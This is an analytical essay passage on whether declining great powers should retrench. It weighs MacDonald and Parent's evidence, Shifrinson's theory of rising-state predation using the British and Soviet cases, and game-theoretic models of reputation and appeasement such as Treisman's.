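The three states that refused to retrench are too few to reveal even a large advantage in refusing. If such a state had a 60 percent chance of recovering, well above the rate for those that retrenched, all three would still fail to recover about one time in sixteen.

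The evidence could be much better than this, or worse, depending on whether the four doubtful cases count as retrenchment. If they do not, eleven states retrenched and seven did not, and the strength of the evidence depends heavily on how many of the six recoveries are in each group.

| States that retrenched | How many of them recovered | How many others recovered | Chance of a result at least this favourable if retrenchment had no effect |
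|---|---|---|---|
| **15** | 6 | 0 of 3 | 0.27 |
| **11** | 6 | 0 of 7 | 0.025 |
| **11** | 5 | 1 of 7 | 0.20 |
| **11** | 4 | 2 of 7 | 0.57 |

If all six recoveries were among the eleven states that clearly retrenched, luck is a poor explanation, because the chance of that result is only one in forty. If even one of the doubtful states recovered, the chance rises to one in five. If all four did, only two of the eleven clear retrenchers recovered (18 percent), compared with four of the other seven states (57 percent), which would reverse the finding.

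Someone who already knows that a state recovered may also find it easier to describe its earlier policy as wise retrenchment. In *Paul K. MacDonald & Joseph M. Parent's "Twilight of the Titans"* (2018), a short article about the book, MacDonald and Parent remark on how strong hindsight bias is in general. People who don't know the outcomes could code the policies to guard against this bias, but anyone qualified to judge British policy in 1908 probably knows what came next.

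The calculation also treats every case as independent. Britain is the declining power in six of the book's 16 cases, so a peculiarity of British politics or geography could affect all six. The true uncertainty is therefore larger than any figure in the table.

### The GDP measure

Zelikow thinks the dataset misses some of the most important declines of the period. It omits China's Great Leap Forward of 1958 to 1962, when the drive to industrialise was a disaster and tens of millions of people starved, and the Cultural Revolution, which later threw Chinese society into turmoil. It also omits the American difficulties of the 1970s.

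The two Chinese episodes led to different policies. Around the time of the Great Leap Forward, China broke with the Soviet Union, attacked India and eventually sent a large force to support North Vietnam. After the Cultural Revolution, it sought better relations with the United States, which Zelikow considers a definite strategy of retrenchment. He adds both approaches arguably worked, at least by Mao's standards.

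A few cases like these could change the statistics. If a wider dataset added one state that regained its position without retrenching, one of the four non-retrenching states would have recovered, and the probability of getting a result at least as favourable to retrenchment by chance would rise from 0.27 to about 0.53.

MacDonald and Parent had already answered this objection in *Correspondence* (Thompson, Haynes and colleagues 2012), which contains their replies to letters from William Thompson and Kyle Haynes. According to Zelikow, who cites Haynes's letter in particular, MacDonald and Parent defended GDP as an objective measure and said that scholars could not apply the alternatives consistently across countries and periods. They also said that their critics agreed with the underlying argument.

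Zelikow agrees with MacDonald and Parent's conclusion and expects that a dataset three times as large would still support it, though he would have preferred them to search each country's history for great debates about its decline. Those debates might well be a better guide to what leaders thought they were doing. But choosing cases by them would favour retrenchment in another way, because a government that openly debates its decline is probably more likely to respond to it, and one that ignored its decline might never enter the data. Selecting cases by GDP at least includes states whose leaders failed to notice their decline, which are the states a theory about sensible adjustment most needs to explain.

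### Losing first place

In *Retraer, o no retraer, ¿esa es la cuestión?*, Guzmán Castro, who taught international studies at Universidad ORT Uruguay, objects to the kind of state that MacDonald and Parent counted. Castro points out that the theories they challenge concern leading states and their main rivals. Only one of MacDonald and Parent's 18 cases involved a hegemon, a state powerful enough to set the rules for others. The rest included West Germany in 1967 and Britain in 1956, which could rely on American protection. A hegemon has more to lose from a change in the order it built, and no other state to which it can shift the burden.

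MacDonald and Parent partly anticipated this objection in their article, arguing that any great power can retrench and that dividing states into hegemons and others hides important differences within each group. They go a little further in the book, where two of the six case studies treat Britain as a hegemon and the theory allows for leading states to retrench more slowly. But if leading states are slower, the average for all great powers probably overstates how promptly a hegemon will adjust.

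Kori Schake, a foreign policy scholar, makes the same point in *What Other Countries' Experience Tells America About Its Decline*, her review of the book for Defense One. She doubts that Germany cares much whether its economy ranks third or fifth, but the leading state can set the rules. If China took the lead, she expects it would change those rules in ways the United States and its allies might fight to prevent.

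She is also troubled by how often the same two countries appear. Six of the declines are Britain's, and Germany is the rising power in eight. MacDonald and Parent's findings may reflect Britain's unusual skill at managing decline and Germany's unusual aggression rather than a pattern that holds for great powers in general. This worry seems at least as serious as the one about first place. A larger sample of middle-ranking states would be useful if the states were varied, but several more British cases add less evidence than their number suggests.

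Schake also suspects that the kind of government matters more than the study allows. Authoritarian states have no free press to publicise failures and no elections in which voters can choose a different course, so she thinks they persist with bad policies for longer. A count of whether states retrenched could hide this difference, because a government that changed course after four wasted years would look the same as one that did so in the first year.

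Only three of the book's 16 cases date from after 1945, as Ma notes, and all of the detailed case studies are earlier. MacDonald and Parent think that nuclear weapons make retrenchment easier, because a state that can deter an invasion has less to fear from cutting back. Ma thinks nuclear weapons may also encourage leaders to take risks, and doubts that America's allies can share the burden as well as Britain's partners could. There is no historical evidence to settle this disagreement for a hegemon. The United States has held first place throughout the nuclear age, so the dataset contains no state that lost first place while it had nuclear weapons.

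### Which rival, and for what purpose

Castro's other main complaint is that the article looks only at the declining state. In his view, Britain could not respond in the same way to the rise of the United States, Wilhelmine Germany and Hitler's Germany, because the response depends on how far away the rising state is, whether the two states share political values, and whether the rising state is content with the existing order. If he is right, a single success rate for retrenchment averages very different situations, and a government facing a particular rival should be careful about applying it.

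He also asks what a state is retrenching for. He interprets Britain's reduction of its presence in the Americas in the early twentieth century as a way to concentrate its power against Germany. The United States could likewise leave the Middle East to build up its forces in Asia, which would be an expansion as far as relations with China are concerned.

MacDonald and Parent say that British leaders closed peripheral bases and cut defence costs after the South African War for reasons that had little to do with Germany until much later. Castro disagrees, citing the historian Paul Kennedy, who thinks that British planners had begun to suspect the German navy by about 1903. The two accounts are compatible if Britain first cut back to save money and then found a use for the ships. Castro is still right that, under the article's definition, moving forces from peripheral commitments to core ones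 counts as retrenchment only if the total cost falls. A state can easily move its forces without saving anything.

Castro goes too far when he says that the theory leaves no room for states to overreach. His examples are Philip IV of Spain in the Netherlands, Napoleon, Hitler's invasion of the Soviet Union, and the American war in Vietnam. MacDonald and Parent claim only that most great powers retrench once they have lost a rank, and by their own count between three and seven of the 18 did not. Several of Castro's examples also involve states at or near the height of their power. These are good evidence that strong states overreach, but the theory is about states in decline.

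### Cause and effect

Even if retrenching states did recover more often, their circumstances might explain it. The conditions that make retrenchment more likely in the book's account, such as capable allies and little fear of invasion, would also make a state safer if it changed nothing. An island with strong allies can cut its army and will probably remain secure, while a country with a hostile neighbour and no allies may keep every division and still lose a war. Comparing the two is little help in judging how each would have fared under the other's policy.

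Retrenchment may also be a sign of good prospects rather than their cause, because a state that expects to recover may find it easier to retrench. Its leaders can present the cuts as temporary, and its allies have a reason to be patient.

MacDonald and Parent found that states in faster decline retrenched more, which counts somewhat against this explanation. If mainly healthy states retrenched, the mildest declines should have produced the most retrenchment. States in rapid decline presumably had worse prospects to begin with, so the raw comparison might even understate the benefits of retrenchment. Eighteen cases are too few to separate these effects with any confidence.

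MacDonald and Parent claim that declining powers tend to retrench and that the depth of decline determines how they do it. Ma points out that the book's case studies mostly address the second claim and do much less to explain why a government chose retrenchment over alternatives such as preventive war. Case histories that followed that decision closely would be the best way to compensate for a small dataset.

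Regaining a rank is also an imperfect sign of success. A state can move back up because the power that overtook it has lost a war or suffered a revolution. It can also become richer and less safe at the same time. After its defeat in 1905, Russia recovered until its national income was 97 percent of Britain's, which counts as a success by the GDP test. In 1912 it began a large expansion of its armed forces. Zelikow argues that these gains made Russian leaders more assertive and alarmed Germany, and that both effects contributed to the crisis of July 1914.

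Some of the debate has since moved from whether declining powers should retrench to where. Haynes also argues that these powers leave a region faster when their own security is less at stake there. Parent, in *Retrenchment and Regional Tradeoffs*, has reservations about the details but calls this "real progress". Comparing regions is also a promising way to address the shortage of cases, because one declining power can leave several regions at different speeds while its overall decline stays the same.

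### Studies that find more danger

Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, found a much higher rate of war in *Destined for War* (2017). He identified sixteen cases over five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, and counted twelve (75 percent) that ended in war. MacDonald and Parent's highest figure is 22 percent.

Much of the gap comes from the choice of cases. Allison looked for serious rivalries involving a dominant power, which are more likely to attract a historian's attention if they led to war. MacDonald and Parent included every lasting change of rank, even when nobody was likely to fight over it. Timing also contributes, because MacDonald and Parent looked for wars close to the change of rank, and a rivalry may take longer to turn violent. For example, the First World War began six years after the British decline that the book dates to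 1908, just outside a five-year window.

Schake also criticises Allison's cases. She thinks he included some transitions that do not stand up to scrutiny because he needed enough for a dataset. For example, the United States protected all three countries when Britain and France lost ground to Germany after the Second World War. She recognises only one peaceful change of hegemon, from Britain to the United States. For a state at the top, Allison's cases are still more relevant than MacDonald and Parent's, though less carefully defined, and neither set gives a reliable probability of war.

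Other scholars think the danger lies with one kind of declining state, a rising power whose growth slows. In the familiar story, set out in The American Interest (2018), a rising power expands its idea of its interests until it collides with the established powers. Michael Beckley's *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) argues that when such a state's growth slows sharply, it tends to become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad, as it looks for markets and resources to make up for the lost growth.

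Beckley's findings and MacDonald and Parent's could both be right, since a country's growth can slow for years before another country overtakes it. MacDonald and Parent study only states that have already lost rank, so their data would leave out a country in this position, however aggressive it became. Zelikow makes a similar point about Germany before 1914, whose leaders expected to fall behind Russia. On 7 July 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, spoke to an aide about how fast Russian military power was growing. Zelikow does not think that Bethmann was planning a preventive war, but he believes that German fears shaped the crisis. Theories of preventive war are about fear of future decline, and MacDonald and Parent's data leave out the states that feel it most.

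Tudor Onea asks more broadly whether great powers practise restraint at all, meaning self-discipline in using force and in making security commitments. He examined two centuries of data on wars, disputes, alliances and dependencies, and did not limit himself to states in decline. His percentages imply that he classified about 57 wars between states and about 110 wars, many of them colonial, against opponents that were not recognised states. He then looked at two dominant powers that he calls only "seeming cases" of scaling back: Ming China, which gave up its command of the sea in the fifteenth century, and Victorian Britain in its period of "splendid isolation".

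MacDonald and Parent's case studies also begin with Victorian Britain. A government could spend less on its army and stay out of European alliances while its soldiers kept fighting in Africa and Asia, so the same years can look like retrenchment to one scholar and expansion to another. The dispute figures are also consistent with the wars Onea describes. If the average great power starts ten disputes in a given period, a declining power that is 26 percent less likely to start one would still start seven or eight.

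## When rising powers prey on a declining one

Declining powers get into fewer disputes than other great powers, but a government still has to judge whether its rivals will move in if it cuts a particular commitment. Many people who make or discuss American policy expect them to. In May 2021 General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the Middle East, said that Russia and China would be watching "to see if a vacuum opens that they can exploit". Graefrath quotes him and finds the same fear in the commentator Robert Kagan's warning that a retreat would embolden adversaries.

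### From a cut to a loss

This objection describes a chain of events. A declining state makes a visible cut, and a rival concludes that the state will now resist less. The rival tests it with a small demand or incursion, the state gives something up, and the rival tries again elsewhere. Confirming the chain in a particular case requires evidence for each step, because other causes can produce a similar sequence.

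| Step | Evidence that would confirm it | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| **The rival notices the cut** | Its intelligence reports or cables from the time discuss the cut | The rival was watching the state's economy, which was shrinking anyway |
| **It expects less resistance** | Its estimates fall after the cut, and its officials give the cut as the reason | The estimates were already falling |
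| **It probes** | It presses on places it had left alone, and does so more often than with similar states that made no cut | It had planned the move for years |
| **The state loses something** | The state gives up something it would probably have kept without the cut | Its hold on the place was already failing |
| **The rival probes again** | Its leaders point to their first success when they choose the next target | The later crises had local causes |

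People who argue that retrenchment invites attack often show only that a state cut its forces and that a rival later turned aggressive. World Politics Review's *After Military Drawdown, Will America Come Back?*, for example, claims that rapid American demobilisation after the Second World War gave the Soviet Union and North Korea an opening for armed aggression. That may be true, but North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, almost five years after the demobilisation began. Confirming the claim would require records in which Soviet or North Korean leaders gave American cuts as a reason to expect little resistance. The United States was also a rising power at the time, so the case shows at most that cutting forces can be dangerous for any state.

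The second step is the hardest to establish, because decline and retrenchment usually happen together and a rival can see both. Scholars also dispute how much rivals infer about a state's resolve from its concessions.

In the earlier budget example, a state that dropped a commitment and disbanded its forces saved 25 after paying aid, and it lost 8 if a rival gained. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the cut leads the rival to lower its estimate of the state, a 60 percent chance that the rival then probes, and a 60 percent chance that the probe succeeds. The cut then leads to a loss about 22 percent of the time, so the expected loss is 1.7. If each loss leads to another of the same size with probability p, the total expected loss is 1.7 divided by 1 − p. This is about 3.5 when p is 0.5 and about 17 when p is 0.9, and it exceeds the saving of 25 only when p is above 0.93. With numbers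 like these, a critic of the cut has to believe either that almost every loss leads to another or that the first loss would be very large.

### Attacks on states that cut military spending

Atkinson and Williford (2016), in *Should we stay or should we go?*, tested the third step with a statistical analysis of great powers from 1870 to 2007. They found that declining states that retrenched were less likely to become targets of predatory attacks, and had shorter economic declines, than those that did not. Both results contradict what pessimists about retrenchment expect. MacDonald and Parent's study of declines since 1870 compared the dispute rates of declining powers with those of other powers. Comparing declining states with each other is more useful because a declining state can choose whether to retrench but cannot choose to stop declining.

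The study measures retrenchment by falling military spending. Graefrath points out that Atkinson and Williford deliberately leave open whether the state reduced its foreign commitments or its military investment at home. A government counts as retrenching if it shrinks its army but keeps all its foreign commitments, and does not count if it gives up a distant colony but spends all the savings on its home fleet. The study is therefore better evidence about cutting military budgets than about giving up commitments, though the two must often go together.

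Safer states may also spend less on their militaries. In a hypothetical group of 100 declining states, 50 have a hostile neighbour and a 20 percent chance of being attacked, while the other 50 have a 4 percent chance. If cutting military spending has no effect on these risks, but 40 of the safer states and only 10 of the threatened ones make cuts, rivals will attack, on average, 7.2 percent of the states that cut and 16.8 percent of those that did not. Cutting would then appear to more than halve the risk of attack, even though it had no effect.

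This bias could even hide real harm. If cutting spending doubled each state's risk, rivals would attack 14.4 percent of the states that cut, still below 16.8 percent. Controlling for borders, alliances and earlier disputes can reduce the bias but probably can't remove it, because governments also act on secret reports and private conversations that no dataset contains.

Postwar years create a similar problem. Military spending falls steeply after a major war, and for some years the losers are too weak to attack anyone. Any analysis that counts those years as retrenchment will make retrenchment look safer than it is.

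The finding about shorter declines also needs an explanation. Studies have found no consistent effect of military spending on growth, so spending cuts may not account for it. Wars may also prolong economic decline. If so, states that avoided attack recovered sooner for that reason, and the two findings partly reflect the same effect.

Despite these doubts, the result counts against the view that predation follows almost automatically from weakness. A smaller military budget is easy for rivals to see and directly reduces a state's ability to resist, so it should invite attack if any cut does. But the study counts only armed conflict, and a rival can exploit a declining state in many other ways, such as courting its allies, isolating it in negotiations or refusing it a loan.

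### When a rising state helps

Shifrinson (2018) also considers these other kinds of predation in *Rising States, Declining States, and the Future of U.S.-Chinese Relations*, which summarizes his book *Rising Titans, Falling Giants*. He starts from the rising state's interests and asks when that state will weaken a declining power and when it will support one. Before 1914, for example, Germany treated Austria-Hungary's survival as one of its most important goals and backed the empire against Russia.

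Whether a rising state preys on a declining one depends first on whether it can use the declining state against somebody else. Shifrinson gives four conditions for this. Other great powers must threaten the rising state's continued growth, and the declining state must be located where it can help against them. The declining state must also have some prospect of economic and military recovery, and some of its people must want to cooperate with the rising state. The rising state tends to support the declining one when all four conditions hold. Otherwise, support would waste resources on a state that might still get in the way, so the rising state tries to grow at the declining state's expense.

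How hard the rising state tries depends on the declining state's military posture, meaning its ability to inflict military harm on a state that threatens its interests. The two factors together produce four strategies.

| | The declining state has strong forces | The declining state has weak forces |
|---|---|---|
| **It is useful against other rivals** | *Bolstering:* limited and occasional help | *Strengthening:* a sustained effort to keep it a great power |
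| **It is of little use** | *Weakening:* gradual efforts to shift the balance against it | *Relegation:* an all-out effort, short of war, to remove it from the great powers |

A declining state's strong forces discourage predation because the rising state does not want to provoke a crisis or a war. Shifrinson argues that they also discourage generous support, since a well-armed partner can look after itself and may draw its supporters into its own conflicts. If the partner's forces collapse, other powers may break it up or win it over, so a rising state that needs it has to do much more to support it. The same military cut can therefore bring support or predation, depending on whether the rising state needs the declining one.

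If this is right, the chain of predation is incomplete, because a rival that expects less resistance will still not probe if it would rather have the declining state as a partner. Reviewing Shifrinson's *Rising Titans, Falling Giants* in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*, Joseph Parent says that the book's definition of decline yields about half a dozen cases over a century and a half, and that predation was not very frequent and war very infrequent. Parent's own work with MacDonald reaches similarly reassuring conclusions. Half a dozen cases are too few to estimate how often predation happens, and the evidence for the theory comes mainly from two cases that Shifrinson studied in detail.

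### Britain after 1945

The war had left Britain much weaker than the United States and the Soviet Union, but officials in both countries still regarded it as a great power. This mattered because, with three great powers in the world, either of the stronger two could hope to use Britain against the other, as the political scientist Jeffrey Taliaferro explains in a roundtable on Shifrinson's book. Larson introduces the roundtable in *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States*.

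At first the Americans gave limited help, which Shifrinson classifies as bolstering. In 1945 and 1946 they haggled over the terms of loans and refused a formal alliance. Then, in the winter and spring of 1947, the British economy came close to collapse, and British military strength in Western Europe and the Mediterranean fell sharply. American officials could see the Soviet Union taking Britain's place there. They gave Britain $3.2 billion of the $13 billion in the Marshall Plan, the American programme for European recovery, and, according to Taliaferro, let the British government help shape the terms. By 1949 the two countries were allies in NATO.

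A pessimist about retrenchment could fairly reply that British weakness did leave a vacuum in 1947, and that only American money and protection kept the Soviet Union from filling it. That is probably true of some places. The case still shows that a declining power's weakness can bring in a friend as well as an enemy, though Britain was fortunate that the country with the most use for it as an ally was also the richest in the world.

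Shifrinson argues in *The U.S. and Soviet Response to Britain's Decline*, a chapter of his book, that the Soviet Union also supported Britain from 1945 to 1947, hoping to use it against the United States, and turned to predation only after Britain had clearly sided with the Americans in the second half of 1947. His evidence includes Stalin's restraint of the French and Italian communist parties, and memoranda from 1944 and 1945 in which the Soviet diplomats Maxim Litvinov, Andrei Gromyko and Ivan Maisky expected the United States and Britain to become rivals. In early 1947, when British strength was collapsing, the Soviet Union even offered Britain a formal alliance and a division of Europe into British and Soviet spheres of influence.

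Larson disagrees, arguing that Stalin left Western Europe and Greece alone because he wanted Britain to leave Poland to him. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, made the same comparison when he said the Soviet Union had not interfered with the governments of Belgium, France or Greece because they lay in the Anglo-American military zone. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was trying to break British dominance of the Mediterranean. It wanted a base on the Turkish Straits and a trusteeship over one or more of Italy's former colonies, Libya, Somalia and Eritrea, and it kept demanding a share of the colonies until October 1946. In a letter to Stalin and Molotov, Litvinov discussed what it would take "to knock Britain down from her positions".

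Larson's argument is more convincing, because a government that wanted to keep Britain strong would hardly have tried to establish itself on Britain's main sea route. The alliance offer is harder for her to explain, although a plan to divide Europe would have served Soviet interests whatever happened to Britain.

Her version still does not support the simple predation story. The Soviet Union made its demands in 1945 and 1946, before British strength fell sharply, so that fall cannot have caused them. Moscow was testing Britain's position, but Britain and the United States rejected the demands, and Britain lost nothing.

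Stacie Goddard, who also contributed to the roundtable, doubts that Soviet strategy changed as much after 1947 as Shifrinson thinks. He treats the purges in Eastern Europe and the founding of the Cominform, an organisation for coordinating communist parties, as attempts to push Britain out of the ranks of the great powers. Goddard thinks the Soviet Union was responding to the Marshall Plan by tightening control over its own sphere. Her interpretation seems more natural, since Britain had little to lose in most of the countries concerned.

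She also objects to the idea of strategic value. Shifrinson says it depends on geography and the number of great powers, but he also includes whether the declining state is politically available as a partner, which depends on who governs it. In her example, Japan's value to the United States rises or falls with how threatening American leaders consider China, even when the number of great powers stays the same. Shifrinson's 2013 doctoral thesis, *Dilemmas of decline, risks of rise*, used only the number of great powers in place of strategic value. That version is easier to test, because two researchers are more likely to agree on how many great powers there were than on how useful Britain was to Stalin. The later version can accommodate the Soviet change of course in 1947, but it gives a scholar who knows the outcome more freedom to adjust the explanation.

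### The Soviet retreat

In the 1980s the Soviet Union was the declining power, and no third great power threatened the United States enough to make the Soviet Union useful as a partner. Shifrinson's theory therefore predicts that the United States would prey on the Soviet Union throughout, cautiously while Soviet forces were strong and intensely once they weakened.

President Reagan's policy toward the Soviet Union was less predatory than his harsh language suggested, according to Taliaferro's account of Shifrinson's book. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons and an advantage in conventional forces in Central and Eastern Europe, and Reagan's advisers worried about accidental escalation. The administration built up American arms, then signed agreements to reduce arms on both sides after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 and began offering one-sided cuts. Shifrinson thinks the Americans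 designed these agreements to exploit the Soviet Union's economic and military troubles, whereas most accounts treat them as signs of growing trust.

Revolutions overthrew the communist governments of Eastern Europe in 1989. President George H. W. Bush's advisers remained cautious even after the Berlin Wall opened in November, but became much bolder from late January 1990, as Soviet troops began to leave the region. From then until October, they worked to reunite Germany inside NATO and to get the remaining Soviet troops out faster. They also tried to isolate the Soviet Union in the talks on Germany and resisted any new security organisation for the whole of Europe, which might have preserved some Soviet influence. Bush refused Gorbachev's request for a loan of $15 billion to $20 billion to help the Soviet Union move to a market economy. By March 1990, Shifrinson writes, American officials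 had begun to explore extending NATO's influence into Eastern Europe.

American records from early 1990 are unusually good evidence for the second link in the chain. Officials wrote that if Soviet leaders resisted, the United States could remind them "that their troops are fast being pushed out of the region". The officials expected less resistance, citing the departure of Soviet troops, and their policy became more ambitious at the same time.

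The Americans held back when the Soviet Union itself began to break up in the summer of 1991. They wanted to avoid a disorderly collapse and keep Soviet nuclear weapons secure, so they continued to support Gorbachev against his rival Boris Yeltsin. Wohlforth, the fourth member of the roundtable, adds that Soviet military power was still credible so close to home. Nuclear weapons had not saved the Soviet position in Eastern Europe the year before, because a threat to use them to keep East Germany out of NATO would have been hard to believe. But their presence in a collapsing country worried everyone.

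Larson thinks Shifrinson misreads the purpose of American policy. Many of his documents are memoranda by officials below the president, and Bush and his secretary of state, James Baker, may have wanted something else. She relies on a memoir and history by Philip Zelikow and Condoleezza Rice, who both worked on the National Security Council at the time. In their account, Bush and Baker hoped to create a wider European community and decided to do all they could to help Gorbachev succeed, while securing arms agreements before he could fall from power. In July 1990 NATO invited the Soviet Union and the Eastern European countries to send liaison missions, and it did not finally decide to admit Eastern European members until Bill Clinton was president.

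Zelikow and Rice had reason to describe their own policy generously, but Shifrinson's account can be largely true without theirs being false. Bush could have sincerely wanted Gorbachev to survive and still taken everything he could get in Germany. A declining state's losses matter more to it than the other side's motives, and the Soviet Union lost its position in Central Europe within about a year. Motives matter more for predicting other cases, because if Bush acted mainly out of concern for German opinion, a different rising state with the same opportunity might behave differently.

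Parent raises a related difficulty in his review for Strategic Studies Quarterly. Itzkowitz Shifrinson's theory depends on objective shifts in power, but much of his evidence is what leaders said about those shifts. Parent asks whether the theory would be any less right if leaders had said other things but acted the same way. The statements do help rule out other explanations. In *Partnership or Predation?*, Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) argues that his account fits both main cases better than explanations based on trade ties or ideology. If ideology had driven American policy, the Americans should have become gentler as Gorbachev liberalised.

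The Soviet case also leaves unclear what made the country vulnerable. Zelikow and Rice say that in early 1990 the Soviet Union still had more than 400,000 troops in East Germany and that nobody in Washington considered Gorbachev's position hopeless. If an army that large counts as a weak posture, military strength in Shifrinson's theory must include the will and political freedom to use it. Graefrath's idea of authority seems to describe the problem better, since a great power can lose authority over a place while its soldiers are still there. The Soviet Union had largely lost its authority in East Germany, where public pressure was driving events.

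The Soviet Union is a doubtful example of voluntary retrenchment going wrong, because the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe came before most of the withdrawals, and the new governments wanted the troops out. Gorbachev's earlier concessions and his reluctance to use force probably made those revolutions easier, so retrenchment was part of the cause. But by 1990 the alternative was to hold several countries by force with a failing economy, and it is hard to say how much harm the withdrawals themselves did compared with that.

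The Americans' success may have later done them some harm. Taliaferro traces Russian interference in Ukraine and in Western democracies partly to resentment over how the Cold War ended, though he does not accept that American policy caused it. Relegation removed the Soviet Union from the great powers but could not guarantee that Russia would remain weak. A rising state that foresees a rival's recovery has another reason for restraint, although American officials in 1990 seem to have given it little weight.

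### Distant commitments and core forces

Shifrinson's theory implies that two cuts with the same net saving can carry very different risks. Suppose a declining state that no rival needs as a partner has a strong home army and an expensive group of overseas bases. If the state closes the bases and keeps the army, a rival may gain some influence near the old bases but still has reason to be careful elsewhere. If the state instead keeps the bases and halves the army, it is exposed to relegation, because it has the same commitments and less ability to punish anyone who challenges them.

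The Soviet Union shows why governments can find it hard to separate the two kinds of cut. Its troops in Eastern Europe kept distant countries in its sphere and also formed the outer defence of its own territory, so withdrawing them both gave up commitments and weakened the core. Britain could leave a colony on another continent without bringing an enemy army any closer to London. In the earlier calculation, such an overseas loss might subtract 8, but losing a buffer next to the homeland could subtract much more than the 25 that the state saved. A government planning a cut should therefore identify which forces serve both purposes before it counts the savings.

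A state that others need has less to fear from cutting its forces, and may even get more help afterwards, as Britain did in 1947. But it would be unwise for a government to disband core forces because a stronger state currently finds it useful, since it doesn't control whether the help continues. Such help lasts only while the rising state has another rival to worry about, and it can end after an election or a change of alliance, whereas rebuilding an army takes years.

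Atkinson and Williford's spending measure cannot separate these risks, because closing distant bases and shrinking the home army can cut the budget by the same amount. A better test would count the two kinds of cut separately and record whether the declining state was useful to its rivals. It would also need to include pressure short of armed conflict. Otherwise, the data would show 1990 as a year of peace despite American policy that year.

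In 2018 Shifrinson applied the theory to the United States and was fairly optimistic. China was rising in a region with several possible challengers (Japan, Russia and India), so it might have some use for a declining United States. Even if those countries fell behind, American military strength should keep Chinese predation cautious. The first argument looks weaker now that Russia has moved much closer to China. In an earlier interview with MIT News, he had advised a declining United States to pull back in a region with several strong powers, because trying to maintain its position there encourages allies to leave the work to the United States.

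Goddard agrees that China is more likely to weaken the United States gradually than to attempt its relegation, but she asks whether gradual weakening might prepare the way for relegation. A rising state could make small gains for years, none of them worth a war, until the declining state's forces no longer deterred it. She also suggests that China might cooperate in some areas while pressing hard on what it calls its core interests. In that case, the United States could give up a good deal in most of the world at little risk and still face intense predation over the few places China cares about most.

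## What a concession tells rivals

When a great power closes a base, a rival may conclude that the power is running out of strength or resolve and that its other commitments are probably weaker than they look. Or the rival may conclude that the power has chosen to defend fewer places better, so the ones it keeps will be harder to take. Gilpin expected rivals to reach the first conclusion, while MacDonald and Parent lean towards the second.

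A cut is evidence of weakness only if a strong and determined state would have been less likely to make it than a weak one. Suppose rivals think there is an 80 percent chance that a state would fight for its remaining commitments. If determined and irresolute states are equally likely to make a cut, the estimate stays at 80 percent. If 90 percent of irresolute states would make the cut but only 30 percent of determined ones, the estimate falls to 57 percent. Leaving a place that everybody considers a waste of money is therefore safer than leaving one that a determined state would obviously hold. Rivals can also watch where the freed forces go. Ships moved to a more important sea make the state stronger there, whatever rivals conclude from the cut about its will.

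### Yielding to one challenger to deter another

The modern case against concessions comes from a puzzle posed by the economist Reinhard Selten, in which a chain store faces a possible competitor in each of several towns. A price war costs the chain more than sharing the market, so it would give in at the last town, and by the same reasoning at every earlier one. Real chains often fight, and in 1982 two pairs of economists, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained why. If competitors suspect that the chain might enjoy price wars, even a chain that dislikes them can gain by fighting early to keep later competitors guessing, because giving in once would reveal its dislike to everyone.

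Treisman (2004), in *Rational Appeasement*, objects that fighting also uses up resources. His model has a central state and two challengers. Only the state knows whether it is strong or weak, but the challengers share an estimate of the odds. The first challenger either pays what the state demands or refuses, and if it refuses, the state fights or yields. The second challenger sees what happened and then faces the same choice. Both sides lose something in a fight. Only a strong state recovers the payment by fighting, and it recovers less from a second fight than from the first.

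In a small version with invented numbers, the state demands 15 from each challenger, and each side loses 10 if they fight. A strong state has enough forces for only one fight. The challengers think there is an 80 percent chance that the state is strong.

If the state fights the first challenger, the second knows that the state has no usable army left and refuses to pay, however brave the state has proved to be. If the state yields, its army remains intact. The second challenger then has an 80 percent chance of losing 25 (the payment plus the cost of a fight) if it refuses, an average loss of 20, so it prefers to pay 15.

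| Response to the first challenger | What the second challenger does | Total for a strong state | Total for a weak state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fight** | Refuses, and the state yields | 5 | −10 |
| **Yield** | Pays 15 | 15 | 15 |

Strong and weak states both do better by yielding, so the second challenger learns nothing from the concession and still puts the chance that the state is strong at 80 percent. The first challenger can foresee that its refusal will go unpunished, so it always refuses. With these numbers, yielding deters the second challenger only if the challengers already put the chance of strength at 60 percent or more. If they put it at 50 percent, the second would expect to lose 12.5 by refusing and would still not pay.

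The chain-store argument holds again if the first fight does less damage. Suppose a strong state could still recover 11 in a second fight. That fight would then be just worth its cost, so the second challenger would pay rather than risk it. A strong state that fought the first challenger would end up with 20 and a weak one with 5, so a weak state would fight to pass for a strong one. Expecting this, the first challenger would also pay, and the state would collect 30 without fighting. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much one fight weakens the state. A state that is already insolvent is less likely than others to be able to afford a second fight.

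Treisman finds that fighting for reputation works only when the stakes are neither too low nor too high. If they are too low, nobody believes that a weakened state will fight again, and if they are too high, the second challenger would rather risk a fight than pay. A state that expects a very aggressive second challenger may have reason to yield to the first, since even a strong state would then want to save its forces. A state can also demand less in advance from the challengers who mind fighting least. In the example, a challenger whose own cost of fighting is 10 would pay up to 40 to an intact state, while one whose cost is 5 would pay no more than 20.

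If Treisman is right, a state has different reputations for different kinds of dispute. Leaving an expensive and unimportant war reveals little about how a state would act in a less expensive or vital one, because almost any sensible government would leave. He cites Robert Kennedy, who asked how anyone could believe that the United States would stop communism in Berlin if it did not do so in South Vietnam. Treisman answers that everyone, including the Soviet Union, could see that Berlin mattered more. He has more sympathy for Margaret Thatcher's warning that losing the Falklands might invite challenges in Gibraltar and Belize, because the stakes there looked similar.

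Treisman defines appeasement as one-sided concessions made in the hope of avoiding or delaying conflict. It is close to retrenchment because its purpose is to save forces for use against other challengers, so it can succeed even if the first one remains just as hostile. But in his model, a challenger does not become more dangerous by keeping what it has taken. This is a serious omission if the concession is a province with factories and a defensible border. Treisman accepts that conceding is never rational when a challenger intends to destroy the state in one blow.

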